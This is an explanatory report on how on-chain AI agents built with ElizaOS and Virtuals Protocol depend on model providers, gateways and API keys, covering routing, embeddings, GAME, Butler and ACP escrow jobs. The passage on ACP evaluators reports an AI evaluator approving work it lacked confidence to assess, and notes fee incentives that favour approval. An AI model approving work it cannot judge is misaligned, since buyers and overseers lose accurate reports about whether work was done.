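# How crypto AI agents depend on centralized model APIs

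## What an on-chain agent is and which parts run off-chain

An on-chain agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and a blockchain wallet to carry some of them out. These agents trade cryptocurrency, give investment advice, post on social media and sell small services to one another. They drew wide attention in late 2024, when the projects ElizaOS and Virtuals Protocol made them easy to build and launch.

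An on-chain agent uses a crypto wallet and an AI model. Blockchain designers set out to make payments that no company could block, but the model usually runs on the servers of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which can refuse requests at any time. How much of the agent that company can disable depends on which parts need the model. Most of the parts run outside the blockchain.

### Basic concepts

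A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers hold in identical copies. The computers use a shared procedure to agree on each new batch of transactions (a block), so no central authority has to maintain the ledger. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that those computers run whenever a transaction calls it. It can hold funds and release them when conditions in its code are met. A wallet lets its holder control an address on the ledger with a private key, a secret number that authorises transactions. The software or device holding that key is the signer.

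A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text that generates new text in response to input text, called a prompt. Inference means running such a model to get an output. An API (application programming interface) is a fixed format in which one program requests something from another, usually over the internet. An API key is a secret string sent with each request to identify a paying account, and the company that issued it can revoke it. A model provider is a company that runs models on its own or rented servers and sells access to them through an API. In principle, anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it without a provider, subject to its licence.

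An on-chain agent's model runs off the chain, along with nearly everything around it. A smart contract could in theory contain the model, but every computer that validates the chain has to repeat each contract's work. That is fine for moving a balance between two addresses but impractical for running a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI agents for blockchains, sorts the parts into four layers: an application that takes the user's request, the agent with its model and memory, a set of tools for reading from and writing to blockchains, and the blockchain itself. The first three are ordinary software on ordinary computers, and only the blockchain is decentralized infrastructure.

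The survey also grades agents by autonomy. Some only answer questions about a wallet's contents, others carry out explicit commands, such as swapping one token for another, and a few pursue a goal over many steps. Romandini and colleagues describe the goal-directed kind as largely experimental. These agents are also the most affected when the model is unavailable, because no user is present to give the next command.

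### One decision cycle

The steps are easiest to follow in a deployment described in detail by its operator, the person or organisation that deploys an agent, holds its accounts and can change its configuration. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded their users' real money for 21 days on Base, a blockchain network run by the exchange Coinbase. The paper comes from DX Research Group, which built and operated the system. Each agent went through the whole cycle 12 to 15 times an hour.

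A cycle starts with data collection. The runtime, a long-running program on a server that the operator owns or rents, fetches token prices, the wallet's balance and, in many agents, new messages from users or social networks. The operator or the company that rents out the server can stop this step by switching the program off. A data service or social network can block the agent's account, but that removes only one source. Balances and past trades are harder to withhold, because any computer with a copy of the public ledger can supply them.

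The runtime then writes the prompt on the same server, under the operator's control. In DX Research Group's system, the prompt combined market data, the agent's holdings, its recent actions, its stored memory and the user's instructions in order of priority. Small changes to the prompt had large effects. In testing, Barton and colleagues moved one sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph to the first, and the share of the model's reasoning traces that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. An agent's behaviour therefore depends on both the choice of model and text that outsiders normally don't see.

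Next the runtime sends the prompt to the model. If the operator uses a model provider, the runtime sends a web request with the API key attached, and the provider checks the key, runs inference on its own machines and returns text. A company with no stake in the agent can therefore halt the cycle by revoking the key, rejecting the request or no longer offering the model. DX Research Group instead ran one open-weight model for all 3,505 agents, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model served with SGLang on a fixed allocation of hardware. An operator who serves a downloaded model on its own machines needs no provider's key but has to do the provider's job itself. A fault in the group's single installation could have stalled every agent at once.

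The model returns text, which the runtime has to turn into a command. DX Research Group required exactly one of three commands per cycle: buy, sell or observe (do nothing). Its software rejected malformed answers, then checked the rest against limits on trade size, price movement and permitted tokens. All of this ran off-chain. At this point the operator, who writes the checks, can stop any trade the model proposes.

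If the trade passes, the runtime builds a transaction and sends it to the signer. The signer may be on the operator's server or with a specialised wallet company, and whoever controls it can refuse to sign. On Virtuals, for instance, the human owner decides how freely the agent may sign and can return to approving transactions by hand, according to Tiger Research's *Virtuals Protocol*. The signed transaction then goes to the network, whose computers add it to a block and run the smart contract that swaps the tokens. Until this point in the cycle, the blockchain has only supplied the agent with data. Once the trade has settled, neither the operator nor the model provider can reverse it.

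A contract can also divide these powers more finely. In DX Research Group's deployment, each user's money sat in a separate contract called a vault. The agent's side could submit swaps from the vault but could not withdraw money or change the user's settings. The user could pause the agent, withdraw uninvested funds, or order an emergency sale, but could not pick individual trades. None of these permissions belonged to a model provider.

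Last, the runtime stores a memory of what the agent saw, what it did and what resulted. This memory is normally kept in a database that the operator controls, and either the operator or the company hosting the database can cut off access. A model ordinarily retains nothing between requests, so the runtime has to add the relevant history to each new prompt. Agents that ran for the whole of DX Research Group's trial went through more than 6,000 such cycles.

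Over the 21 days, the system ran 7.5 million cycles and produced roughly 300,000 actions on the blockchain, about one for every 25 times an agent consulted the model. Someone watching only the wallets would have missed most of what the agents did. An agent that mostly decides to wait needs the model just as often as one that trades, and the parsing, checking and signing can't happen if the model's answer doesn't arrive.

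### ElizaOS and Virtuals Protocol

Few operators write all of this themselves. Most start from an agent framework, which is reusable software that connects the model, memory, wallet and tools. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) treats ElizaOS and Virtuals Protocol as the two dominant frameworks for agents in decentralized finance.

ElizaOS is open-source software written in TypeScript. An online investment collective called ai16z popularised it from October 2024 with its own trading agent, and the project took its present name in January 2025 to avoid confusion with the venture capital firm a16z. *Eliza* (Gao, Walters and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the software's developers, stresses that every part of it is a regular program under the user's full control. This is true of the runtime, but the developers' sample code for starting an agent selects Anthropic as the model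 provider, and the user does not control what happens on Anthropic's servers. The operator can choose another provider in the character file, the configuration that also sets the agent's personality.

In ElizaOS, the ability to trade comes from plugins, add-on modules that the operator chooses from a registry of more than 90. An "ElizaOS agent" may therefore be unable to send a transaction.

Virtuals Protocol is more of a managed service. It supplies infrastructure for agents and, since October 2024, a launchpad where a project can issue a token tied to its agent. Estimates of its size vary by source and by whether they count tokens or agents. Dataconomy (2025) put the number of agent tokens launched there at more than 17,000 as of February 2025. Yu and colleagues give the same round figure for agents launched by September 2025, so growth in between must have been slow. A year after the first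 count, Virtuals Protocol (2026) reported over 18,000 agents, while BeInCrypto (2026) found that only one or two new tokens a day were launching in early 2026.

The number of agent launches on Virtuals' own dashboard had jumped to more than 45,000 by August 2026, with about 2.5 million completed jobs, according to the market analysis *Virtuals Got Robinhood's Traffic and Kept Almost None of It* (2026). Some of the increase may come from Robinhood Chain, a new blockchain network on which Virtuals has been active since July, and some from a change in what the company counts. Because the launch total does not fall when an agent stops running, it is a poor guide to how many agents are sending requests to a model today.

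### What outsiders can find out

Yu and colleagues, two of whom work at the crypto investment firm Pantera Capital, tried to find out what such agents do. They started with 1,900 AI-tagged crypto projects that had traded between October 2024 and November 2025, and a smaller set of venture-funded ones. Of these, 1,035 counted as investment agents because they worked with decentralized finance, were mainly for investment, and described themselves as using AI. The researchers then chose ten to examine closely. They favoured large projects and a variety of types, so the ten are not a random sample, and the researchers do not present them as one.

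Three of the ten prominent agents traded actively with pooled funds. Two followed passive strategies, such as moving deposits between interest-paying vaults, and the remaining five gave advice or simulated trades. For those five, losing the model would interrupt the advice or simulations but leave no open position unmanaged.

Four of the ten had public wallet addresses, but Yu and colleagues still could not verify whether software had executed the trades on its own or a person had signed them by hand. A signature proves that someone or something used the private key, but not what prompted the signing. This matters for any estimate of dependence, because a wallet whose trades come from a person could keep trading after a model provider had closed the account. An outside observer might then conclude that the agent had survived the cut-off, when a person had been making the decisions all along.

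The researchers also interviewed core contributors to both frameworks. The Virtuals team said most agents on its platform were basic API integrations, with "not a ton that are advanced execution level". The ElizaOS team said language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. Two interviews are thin evidence, and Yu and colleagues do not treat them as representative, but neither team had an obvious reason to disparage its own platform.

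"Basic API integration" suggests a small amount of code on top of other companies' services, and a program like that has little to fall back on when one of those services goes away. But the phrase doesn't identify the services. The API might belong to OpenAI, a price feed or a social network, and the interviews as reported give no breakdown.

Outsiders also can't look up which model a particular agent uses. The code of ElizaOS is public, but an individual agent's plugin settings are not, and neither the model's name nor the API key needs to appear in a blockchain transaction. Public registries of agents are another place to look. The largest effort of this kind is ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on a blockchain so that strangers can find and rate them. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration on three blockchains up to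 13 May 2026 and found more than 170,000.

Only 3% of those entries on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file with at least one live service address, or roughly 12,000 agents in all. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions had created nearly half of the registrations. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers the first 10,000 entries on that chain but has readable descriptions for only some of them.

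Even a complete registry would not reliably show which language model an agent uses or which company runs that model. The file that Xiong and colleagues describe lists an agent's service addresses, its identities on other blockchains, the kinds of trust check it supports and whether it accepts a certain type of payment. They mention no field for the model or the company. An operator could name them in the free-text description, but nobody would have to keep it current.

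No public census records which model providers on-chain agents use, so any percentage for OpenAI's or Anthropic's share would be a guess. The providers' own logs contain part of the answer, but a request for text may not reveal that the reply will be used to control a wallet. The public evidence is indirect. Romandini and colleagues list ten research systems for interacting with blockchains and name the model in five. Four of those used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the fifth used open-weight models. ElizaOS is among the systems with no model listed, presumably because each operator picks one. Academic prototypes from 2025 and earlier are weak evidence about commercial agents in late 2026, and DX Research Group's large deployment uses Qwen instead. The frameworks' code and documentation are stronger evidence. They establish which routes a request can take to a model, but not how many agents use each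 route.

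## How ElizaOS sends requests to model providers

ElizaOS doesn't include a language model. The framework can store memories, watch a social network and operate a wallet, but the operator has to connect a model to write the agent's text and make its decisions. In December 2025, some developers found that their agents returned an error even when sent "hi". The most likely cause, according to a development update (elizaOS, 2025), was that they hadn't installed a plugin for any model provider.

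How the operator connects a model provider depends on the version of ElizaOS. Version 2.0.3 came out on 20 May 2026, according to Gitpedia's *Eliza* (2026), and the release notes in NewReleases' *github elizaOS/eliza v2.0.3* describe it as a stable production release. The project has two sets of documentation. The older set is for developers building on the framework and uses examples from version 1. The newer set covers Eliza, an app that wraps the same runtime in extra start-up code. The two sets contradict each other in places, and a few pages are internally inconsistent.

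### One call from start to finish

Before an agent can use a provider, that provider's plugin has to register a handler, a function that sends requests to the provider's API in the format the API expects. The plugin calls `registerModel` with the type of model on offer, the handler, the provider's name and a priority. The name and priority date from a change that elizaOS (2025) announced in May 2025. With two providers connected, the code looks roughly like this:

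```
runtime.registerModel(ModelType.TEXT_LARGE, askClaude, 'anthropic', 100)
runtime.registerModel(ModelType.TEXT_LARGE, askGPT, 'openai', 50)

decision = await runtime.useModel(ModelType.TEXT_LARGE, { prompt: marketSummary })
```

The model type describes a kind of job. TEXT_LARGE covers complex reasoning, TEXT_SMALL covers quick replies, and other types cover images and speech. A trading agent that has just collected its prices and balances would call `useModel` with TEXT_LARGE and its prompt. The runtime then picks the highest-priority handler for that type, according to elizaOS's guide to the model layer. In this example, it picks Anthropic's. If two handlers have equal priority, the runtime uses the one that registered first, according to elizaOS's *Language Model Configuration*.

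The `useModel` line doesn't specify a provider, so the operator can replace Anthropic without changing the agent's logic. A developer can also force the choice by adding a provider's name to the call, but this makes the agent harder to switch to another provider.

The handler then calls an outside company's API, making the agent dependent on that company. In the model-layer guide, the sample OpenAI handler reads a setting called `OPENAI_API_KEY` and passes the key to OpenAI's client library, which sends the prompt to OpenAI's servers. `useModel` then returns the response text to the agent. If the request fails, the runtime is supposed to try the handler with the next-highest priority.

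The API key belongs to the operator's OpenAI account. ElizaOS adds no credential of its own, so OpenAI can't block every ElizaOS agent by revoking a single key. But an operator can run many agents on one account, and if 50 of them share a key, revoking it stops requests from all 50. ElizaOS lets each character file hold its own keys, which limits how many agents lose access when one key is revoked but doesn't help if OpenAI closes the account.

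When an operator has connected several providers, priority numbers determine which one's model makes the trades, but the documentation gives two different sets of numbers. The model-layer guide's sample code ranks OpenAI at 100, Anthropic at 95 and Ollama, a program for running models locally, at 50. *Language Model Configuration* ranks Anthropic at 100, OpenAI at 50 and Ollama at 10. An operator with keys for both OpenAI and Anthropic can't tell from these pages which will be used, but the runtime's log records the provider for each operation.

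An operator could easily get the plugin order wrong, as a January 2025 guide to it shows. For high reliability, elizaOS (2025) suggested supplying keys for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that OpenAI would then handle everything, with Anthropic as the backup for text. But the guide's start-up code loads Anthropic's plugin first. Under the guide's own rule that earlier plugins take priority, Anthropic would have handled all the text. An operator who copied the example might not have discovered this until Anthropic closed the account.

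In the newer app, the operator names a primary model in the configuration file, such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the app passes that choice to the runtime, according to elizaOS's *Models*. Each agent in an installation can have a different model. Before version 1, operators named the provider in a `modelProvider` field in the character file. The runtime now ignores that field, so an old character file posted online is poor evidence of which company's model the agent uses today.

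### What an API key switches on

An environment variable is a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Operators use these variables to keep secrets out of the program's code. On start-up, Eliza scans the environment and its own settings files for about 20 names. OPENAI_API_KEY enables the OpenAI plugin, and ANTHROPIC_API_KEY enables Anthropic's. Eliza downloads the plugin if it is missing, so the operator doesn't need to write any code.

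Eliza does this for every key it finds, including any that the operator has forgotten. According to elizaOS's *Core Runtime*, environment variables also take precedence over the configuration file, so whoever controls the server's environment can override the file. A person who uses Eliza through a phone or laptop app may be unable to choose the provider, because the server that the app connects to determines which one handles the request.

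*Model Providers*, in elizaOS's newer documentation, lists 18 backends (services and programs that can run a model for the agent). They divide roughly as follows.

| Kind of backend | Backends | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Companies selling mostly closed models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Gemini, Google Antigravity, xAI, Cohere, Perplexity | An account with that company |
| Developers of open-weight models that also sell access to them | DeepSeek, Mistral, MiniMax, Zai | An account with the developer, though other hosts may offer the same model |
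| Hosts of other developers' open-weight models | Groq, Together AI | An account with the host |
| Gateways | OpenRouter, Vercel AI Gateway, Eliza Cloud | An account with the gateway |
| Local software | Ollama, Local AI | A downloaded model and suitable hardware |

Sixteen of the 18 providers normally involve an account that a company can close. The other two, Ollama and Local AI, need no key. An operator can also set up a custom backend by giving Eliza the web address of any server that accepts requests in a supported format. That server might belong to another company or be in the operator's own office.

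A plugin's name doesn't always identify the company that receives its requests. An agent with the OpenAI plugin installed may never contact OpenAI, because many other services accept OpenAI's request format. In December 2025, developers were using DeepSeek's models by pointing the OpenAI plugin at a DeepSeek address. They could also reach the models through OpenRouter, using an OpenRouter key instead of a DeepSeek one.

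The list of backends is inconsistent. According to its introduction, five plugins come with every release, including Groq but not Anthropic. In the table below it, Anthropic and Google Gemini are included and Groq is a later download. According to a note under the table, DeepSeek, Mistral and several others don't have their own plugins, but the table lists one for each. These inconsistencies don't change which companies an agent can reach, but a plugin that isn't included has to be downloaded from the project's registry before the agent can use it.

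When an agent reaches its model through a gateway, either the gateway or the model's provider can cut it off. OpenRouter, one such gateway, sells access to many companies' models through one account and one key, subject to its own terms of use. If the operator supplies an OpenRouter key and chooses no model, the agent uses one of Google's Gemini models by default, according to elizaOS's *OpenRouter Plugin*. The agent then depends on both companies. Google could withdraw the model without knowing that the agent exists, and OpenRouter could close the account while Google kept serving other customers.

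### Memory search can depend on another company

An agent that searches its memory by meaning also needs embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode the meaning of text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a message arrives, the runtime uses an embedding model to convert it into numbers, compares them with those stored for older messages and documents, and copies the closest matches into the prompt. The chat model runs after that, so one reply can involve two different models.

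ElizaOS treats embeddings as a separate model type with its own handlers. Anthropic's plugin generates text but has no handler for embeddings. If the operator has connected both Anthropic and OpenAI, Anthropic writes the replies and OpenAI produces the embeddings. *Language Model Configuration* recommends this pairing, which makes the agent depend on both companies. If OpenAI closed the operator's account, the agent could still write replies but could not search its memory.

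This kind of failure may be hard to notice. If a component that gathers context for the prompt crashes, Eliza replaces its output with a short error message and continues. An agent whose memory search failed in this way could keep proposing trades without the history it normally relies on.

The newer app avoids the second dependency by default because it includes a local embedding plugin. elizaOS's *Local Embedding Plugin* describes the plugin as a required part of the memory system that makes no calls to an outside API. The default model is Nomic Embed Text v1.5, which produces 768 numbers for each piece of text, according to elizaOS's *Memory*. Eliza registers this plugin before any model provider's plugin and gives its embedding handler a priority of 10, while the cloud providers' handlers have a priority of 0. The operator can choose OpenAI or Google for memory search instead.

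Those priorities conflict with the older developer documentation, where the sample OpenAI plugin registers its embedding handler at priority 100. A plugin with that setting would take precedence over the local model, which has a priority of 10, and ElizaOS would send the agent's memories to OpenAI. The page on memory is probably more reliable because it describes more specifically what the app does at start-up, but operators can check the log to be sure.

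Other elizaOS pages describe the local model differently. A page on document search keeps the Nomic model but caps its output at 384 numbers, while *Local AI Plugin* lists a model from the project's own Eliza-1 family as the default. All of these models run on the operator's machine, so the differences don't change the conclusion about dependence. They matter more to an operator who upgrades, because an agent can't compare a 384-number embedding with the 768-number ones already in its database.

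The documented arrangements leave an agent with anything from no outside accounts to two:

| Setup | Source of text | Source of embeddings | Outside accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI keys, version 1 | Anthropic | OpenAI | 2 |
| OpenAI key only, version 1 | OpenAI | OpenAI | 1 |
| OpenRouter key only | OpenRouter | OpenRouter, in later versions | 1 |
| Anthropic key, newer Eliza app | Anthropic | Operator's machine | 1 |
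| Ollama only | Operator's machine | Operator's machine | 0 |

OpenRouter's row depends on the ElizaOS version. The January 2025 guide lists OpenRouter for text only, as does an older plugin page where elizaOS tells operators to add Ollama for embeddings. *Language Model Configuration* lists OpenRouter for both text and embeddings. Embedding support probably arrived around version 1.6.5, because the release notes in NewReleases' *github elizaOS/eliza v1.6.5* mention a new OpenRouter embedding option.

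The January 2025 guide also says Ollama is always available as a fallback for embeddings, but the start-up code in the same guide loads the Ollama plugin only if the operator has supplied an address for it. Even with the plugin loaded, somebody has to install Ollama and download a model, so operators can't count on this fallback unless they have set it up themselves.

### Eliza Cloud

Eliza Cloud, the project's hosted service, is a gateway to other companies' models and can also host the agent. If the operator turns it on, or even just saves an Eliza Cloud key in the configuration, the app removes every direct provider plugin from its start-up list and loads the Eliza Cloud plugin instead. According to *Core Runtime*, the project does this because direct plugins would be redundant and could cause routing conflicts.

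In Cloud mode, an agent can reach models only through Eliza Cloud, even if its settings file also contains working Anthropic and OpenAI keys. If Eliza Cloud closed the operator's account, the agent could not use those keys until someone turned Cloud mode off and restarted it.

In cloud mode, the operator's key comes from Eliza Cloud, so Anthropic's customer is presumably Eliza Cloud, and Anthropic may be unable to tell the agents behind it apart. That makes it harder for Anthropic to single out an agent. But closing Eliza Cloud's account would cut off Claude for every agent that reaches it through the service, including those whose operators had broken no rule.

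elizaOS describes all model calls as going through the gateway in this mode. Embeddings are probably an exception. The local embedding plugin is a core part of the app, not one of the direct provider plugins that Cloud mode removes, and its handler has priority over any cloud provider's. If so, an agent that loses Eliza Cloud can still search its memory but can't write anything with what it finds.

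As of May 2026, Eliza Cloud's documented defaults were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini for small tasks and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for large ones. An agent with those settings depends on Eliza Cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic. If Anthropic withdrew its model and the gateway didn't substitute another, the agent could still produce quick replies but would fail at the complex reasoning that a trade is likely to need.

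The Eliza Cloud plugin's instructions, which Pkg Stats' *@elizaos/plugin-elizacloud-root* reproduces for an early version 2 release, give OpenAI's GPT-5 as the default large model. The plugin uses this default only when nothing else has set a model, and the app sets Claude Sonnet 4.6 first. A developer who uses the plugin without the app would therefore get OpenAI for both model sizes. These are the most recent published defaults, and the service may well have moved to newer models by December 2026.

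It is also unclear how strictly the newest code keeps to a single gateway. In a more recent description of the project, elizaOS describes Eliza as routing each capability separately to local software, a direct provider or Eliza Cloud. An agent could then use, for example, Eliza Cloud for images and a direct Anthropic key for text. This conflicts with the rule that Cloud mode removes all the direct plugins, unless the project has since relaxed it.

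### What the defaults encourage

An ElizaOS agent can run without an API key from any commercial model provider, because Ollama can generate its text and the local plugin can generate its embeddings. In that sense, the project's description of itself as model-agnostic is accurate.

Most of ElizaOS's examples use hosted models. An older copy of the front page of elizaOS's official repository advertises support for all major models, but the only API key in its five-minute quick start is OpenAI's. In the list of 18 backends, only Anthropic is marked "Recommended". The newer app's sample configurations repeatedly use Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the primary model and OpenAI's GPT-5 as the fallback. *Models* lists 11 options for first-time setup, and the only local one, Ollama, comes last.

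The project has also promoted gateways. In December 2025 it made Eliza Cloud the first and default choice in the command that creates a new agent, and added a browser login that fills in the key automatically. This spared newcomers the error that people had been getting when they typed "hi", and probably also brought the service customers. A few weeks later, core contributors recommended OpenRouter to developers who wanted several models in one agent (elizaOS, 2026). One of their examples used Anthropic for calculations and forecasts and OpenAI for general reasoning. That agent uses two companies' models, but all its requests depend on one OpenRouter key.

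These defaults probably matter most for small operators who accept them during setup. In December 2025 the default was Eliza Cloud, so a newcomer who accepted it might not have chosen a model company at all. Large operators are more likely to choose a provider deliberately or, like DX Research Group, run their own model.

Some of the newer defaults reduce dependence on outside providers. Embeddings now run locally unless the operator changes the setting, and the project has its own family of downloadable models, Eliza-1. Generating text locally still takes more effort than using a commercial provider, where the operator pastes a key into a file and picks a model. The instructions for Ollama have four steps, starting with installing the program and creating a model, and the operator needs a machine that can run the model.

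## How Virtuals agents obtain model output

An ElizaOS operator normally picks a model company and holds an account with it. The operator of a "Virtuals agent" may do neither, since the term covers several arrangements. The agent may get its decisions from GAME, a planning engine that Virtuals Protocol runs. It may be one of Virtuals' own services, such as the Butler assistant, which uses a Google model. It may buy inference through Virtuals from its own wallet. Or it may run in another company's software and use Virtuals only as a marketplace. The arrangement determines who can cut off the model's output.

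An agent's token doesn't indicate which arrangement the agent uses. Virtuals Protocol's *About Virtuals* says developers can build with any framework, so an agent with a token on Virtuals' launchpad might run on ElizaOS with an Anthropic API key. GAME is also open to developers who have never launched a token.

### GAME

GAME chooses an agent's next action. Virtuals Protocol's *Introducing GAME* describes it as a decision-making engine built on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. Developers connect to it through a software development kit (SDK), a code library they install on their own computer or server.

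An agent made with the SDK has a high-level planner and one or more workers. The high-level planner generates tasks from a goal and a description of the agent's personality and surroundings. Each worker is a low-level planner that receives a task and selects which functions to use for it. A function is ordinary code, usually written by the developer, that does something specific, such as posting a message, looking up a price or swapping two tokens.

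Virtuals Protocol's *Virtuals Python SDK Library*, which Virtuals has since replaced with a newer version, includes a toy agent called Chaos. Its goal is to "Conquer the world by causing chaos", and its surroundings are an apple, a banana, an orange, a chair and a table. One of its workers throws fruit and the other throws furniture. The planner might first assign the fruit thrower to make a mess. That worker picks the function for taking an object and applies it to the apple. The function runs on the developer's computer and reports success, and the worker then picks the throwing function. If the worker picked the chair by mistake, the function would return an error, which the worker could use in its next choice. A trading agent would follow the same steps with functions that check balances and swap tokens.

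The functions run on the developer's side, but Virtuals chooses which ones to run. To create an agent, the developer supplies a GAME API key, which Virtuals issues through its website. The sample code contains no key from a model company. If Virtuals revoked the GAME key, the developer would still have the functions and the wallet but would need another way to choose actions. The sample code in Socket's *@virtuals-protocol/game*, a copy of the TypeScript SDK's documentation, makes the agent take a step every 60 seconds, so its requests would start to fail within about a minute after Virtuals revoked the key.

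The SDK is open source, so developers can read and change the code that calls GAME, but it doesn't replace the GAME service itself. According to a comment in the Chaos code, developers lose whatever they have added unless they compile the agent before running it, which suggests that Virtuals' servers also keep a copy of the agent's definition.

Virtuals can probably also tell what a GAME agent is for, because GAME receives the agent's goal and a list of everything it can do, which is more than a plain request for text would reveal. The code for the example Twitter bot in Virtuals Protocol's *game node* also gives the planners the bot's username, follower count and a limit of 15 tweets. A trading agent would supply its balances and open positions in the same way.

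GAME's models have all been open-weight. The TypeScript SDK's default was the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Developers could also choose the smaller Llama 3.3, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, or DeepSeek's R1 and V3. A proposed change to the SDK's code removes both DeepSeek models and switches two sample agents from R1 to Llama. It is unclear why the change was proposed or whether Virtuals adopted it.

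The change would affect agents moving from GAME Cloud, an older service in which Virtuals hosted the whole agent. Virtuals' conversion tool gives an agent Llama 3.3 whenever it doesn't recognise the model in the agent's settings. With DeepSeek off the list, the tool would switch an agent configured for DeepSeek to Llama and print a success message.

Open weights give GAME's users little protection against losing access to a model. A developer could download DeepSeek's R1 after Virtuals dropped it, but the sample code has no setting for connecting GAME to a self-hosted model, so the developer would have to replace the planner as well. It is unclear whether Virtuals ran the models on its own machines or paid another company to run them. If another company ran them, it could also have stopped the service.

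GAME may now be a small part of what Virtuals offers. Virtuals has deprecated GAME Cloud, and the TypeScript package was last updated on 21 April 2025, according to Socket. The models in the SDK date from 2024 and early 2025, and Virtuals' newer guides mostly cover other products. There is no public count of the agents that still send requests to GAME.

### Butler and other services that use Google's models

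Butler is an assistant that people use to hire agents on Virtuals. They can reach it on Virtuals' website or by tagging it on X. For instance, someone could tag Butler under a post with a price chart and ask it to place a trade based on the chart.

Google Cloud's *Virtuals Protocol drives the economic contribution of autonomous AI agents* reports that Butler gets its answers from Gemini 3 Flash, which Virtuals accesses through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI models. Google Cloud wrote the account to promote its products, so its praise for them is weak evidence. The account is much better evidence of which products Virtuals was using, although Virtuals may have changed models since.

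Google's customer is Virtuals, not the person who tags Butler. If Google closed Virtuals' account, Butler would stop working for everyone until Virtuals connected another model. The more than 1,300 agents that people could hire through Butler would keep their own models, unless those also came from Google.

Virtuals had run into rate limits, which are caps on how many requests a customer can send in a given period, with most of the other models it tested for Butler. The chat interface also became unreliable at full scale. Celeste Ang, Virtuals' head of developer relations, also said that Gemini's options for customising prompts reduced the number of refused queries. An agent with an account in good standing can therefore still fail to get an answer, either because it has sent too many requests or because the model refuses one.

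Google also supplies the search engine for Virtuals' marketplace, Vertex AI Search, which indexes each agent's name, description, services, success rate and reviews. Without it, sellers would be harder to find, but a buyer who knew a seller's blockchain address could still place an order.

### An ACP job from request to payment

The marketplace runs on the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP), a set of smart contracts and supporting services through which agents hire one another. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) sets out its rules as a draft standard for Ethereum-compatible blockchains. The standard uses the terms "client" and "provider", but "buyer" and "seller" are clearer here because a seller on ACP is usually not a model provider.

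Suppose one agent hires another to design a logo for $5. Payment is in USDC, a token designed to be worth one US dollar.

1. The buyer creates a job on the blockchain, with a description, an expiry time and the address of an evaluator, who will judge the work. The buyer can choose the seller now or later.
2. The seller proposes a price of 5 USDC.
3. The buyer pays 5 USDC into escrow, where a smart contract locks the money until the conditions for payment or refund are met. The contract rejects the payment if the buyer's figure doesn't match the agreed price.
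4. The seller makes the logo off-chain and submits a reference to it, such as a link or a digital fingerprint of the file.
5. The evaluator approves or rejects the logo. If the evaluator approves it, the contract pays the seller. If the evaluator rejects it, the contract refunds the buyer.

If nobody has decided the job by its expiry time, anyone can trigger a refund to the buyer.

The seller keeps 95% of the payment and the protocol takes 5%, according to *AI Agent 也要自己赚钱、自己付账、自己续命了*, a Chinese-language guide to Virtuals' services by 小白. If the job has a separate evaluator, the evaluator also gets 5%, which leaves the seller with 90%. For the $5 logo, the seller would receive $4.75, or $4.50 with an evaluator.

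Once the seller has submitted the logo, only the evaluator can approve or reject it. The buyer can't take the money back before the expiry time, which protects the seller from a buyer who accepts the logo and then refuses to pay. But the smart contract can't inspect the logo, so it checks only that the approval came from the evaluator's address.

One of ACP's general-purpose evaluators also uses Gemini 3 Flash. The model compares the buyer's request, the negotiated terms and the finished work, checks for omissions or changes in scope, and produces a structured result. According to Google Cloud, this result determines whether the job is completed or rejected. In these jobs, whether money is released from a blockchain escrow depends on a response from Google's servers.

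Google can withhold the answer, but it can't redirect the payment to itself because it doesn't hold the escrow or the evaluator's private key. If Google withheld the answer, the evaluator's operator could use another model or ask a person to judge the logo. The buyer couldn't appoint a new evaluator, because the standard fixes the evaluator's address when the buyer creates the job.

An evaluator also needs a rule for when its model gives no usable answer. *ERC-8183* has no option to abstain. In the online discussion of the standard, one participant pointed to a job in another implementation where the evaluator approved work despite having too little confidence to assess it. If the model refuses or returns an error, the evaluator's code likewise has to approve the work, reject it or do nothing, and that choice determines who gets the money.

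The evaluator's fee may encourage approval. In Crapis and colleagues' account, the contract returns the escrow to the buyer after a rejection, leaving nothing there to pay the evaluator. If the 5% comes out of escrow, an evaluator earns it only by approving the work. Forkast's *The machine as buyer* points out that Virtuals' $1 million monthly programme, which rewards agents for earning revenue, can make it profitable to simulate trade. Evaluators' checks offer little protection against this if evaluators have the same incentives as the agents they judge.

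Many jobs probably never reach the Gemini evaluator. The standard lets buyers name themselves as evaluators, and the normal sequence in *acp-cli*, Virtuals Protocol's command-line program for ACP, ends with the buyer approving or rejecting the work. A smart contract can also evaluate work that code can check, such as a mathematical proof. Google Cloud doesn't say how many jobs its model has judged. If the buyer is an agent that judges the logo itself, the decision depends on the company that supplies its model.

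### Agent Compute

Virtuals also sells inference to agents through Agent Compute, part of a bundle called EconomyOS. Privy, which supplies the wallets for EconomyOS, divides the bundle into identity, capital, commerce and compute. An agent on EconomyOS can have a wallet, an email address and a payment card, and it can pay for its own model from the wallet.

With Agent Compute, the operator sets up an endpoint (a web address that accepts requests) and an API key in Virtuals' console. The agent sends its prompts to that endpoint and pays for the answers from a prepaid USDC balance. Without Agent Compute, a person normally opens an account with a model provider, attaches a credit card and gives the agent a key. The agent then loses access to the model if the card expires or the person stops paying.

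The operator can set the agent's wallet to top up the balance automatically when it falls below a chosen threshold, for example by transferring $50 when the balance drops below $10. 小白 describes how an agent could earn USDC from ACP jobs, spend it on inference and use that inference to complete more jobs. Fees from trading in the agent's token can also pay for inference.

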